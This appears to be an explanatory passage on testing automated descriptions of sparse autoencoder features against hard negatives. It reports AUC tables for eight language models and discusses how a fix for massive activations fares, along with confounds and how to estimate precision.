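*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes the test harder by collecting up to 50 hard negatives for each feature. These are passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Features with similar decoder directions often represent related concepts. If the target feature responds to dogs and the other to wolves, for example, the hard negatives would include passages about wolves.

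*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports both kinds of score for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models. Either a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model judged them, or the roles were swapped. The score is again an AUC, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | Qwen describes, random | Qwen describes, hard | Mistral describes, random | Mistral describes, hard |
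|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

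Every score is lower with hard negatives. The average falls from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen writes the descriptions and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral does, so about a third of the advantage over chance disappears. Differences between models also shrink. With Qwen's descriptions, Gemma-2-9B scores 0.08 higher than GPT-2 on random negatives, but the two are level on hard ones. Descriptions of the larger model's features therefore seem to get the general topic right more often, but they don't seem to distinguish related features any better.

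Hard negatives can also change the verdict on a training method. The study's main subject is a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in many models' activations. Standard SAEs spread this direction over several features, which then rank among the most important. The proposed fix removes the direction before training and adds it back afterward. With random negatives, the fix clearly raised the description scores of the 100 most important features under both explainers in five models, and raised them slightly in a sixth, Gemma-2-9B. In the first five, the average gains with each kind of negative were:

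| Explainer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.200 | 0.135 |
| Mistral | 0.082 | 0.021 |

With Mistral's descriptions, most of the gain disappears, and in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B the fix scores slightly worse on hard negatives. The other evidence for the fix, such as more reproducible features, doesn't depend on descriptions. But testing the descriptions only on random negatives would overestimate how much more precise they had become.

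A low score on hard negatives can have causes other than a poor description. These SAEs let at most 64 features fire on each token, so a feature can stay inactive on a suitable passage because 64 others had higher values. Feature absorption, where a more specific feature takes over some inputs, has the same effect. In both cases the description fails to predict the feature, but rewriting it may not help. Features with similar directions also don't always fire on similar text. For the most important features of the standard Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, Mistral's descriptions scored higher on hard negatives (0.625) than on random ones (0.586).

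Hard negatives are deliberately unrepresentative of the corpus, so the share that a judge wrongly accepts doesn't directly give the description's precision. Importance sampling weights could correct for this. Suppose a feature fires on 0.01% of passages, and the hard negatives come from the 0.5% where a similar feature fires without it. If a judge accepts 80% of the activating passages, 40% of the hard negatives and none of the rest, accepted passages make up 0.008% + 0.2% of the corpus, and precision is 0.008/0.208, or about 4%.

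Checking the assumption about the remaining passages requires a large sample. If none of 50 sampled passages fit the description, up to about 6% of the remaining passages still could, which would reduce the precision to nearly zero. A small model could search the remaining passages for likely matches and pass only the doubtful ones to a better judge, much as SigLIP chooses images for human raters.
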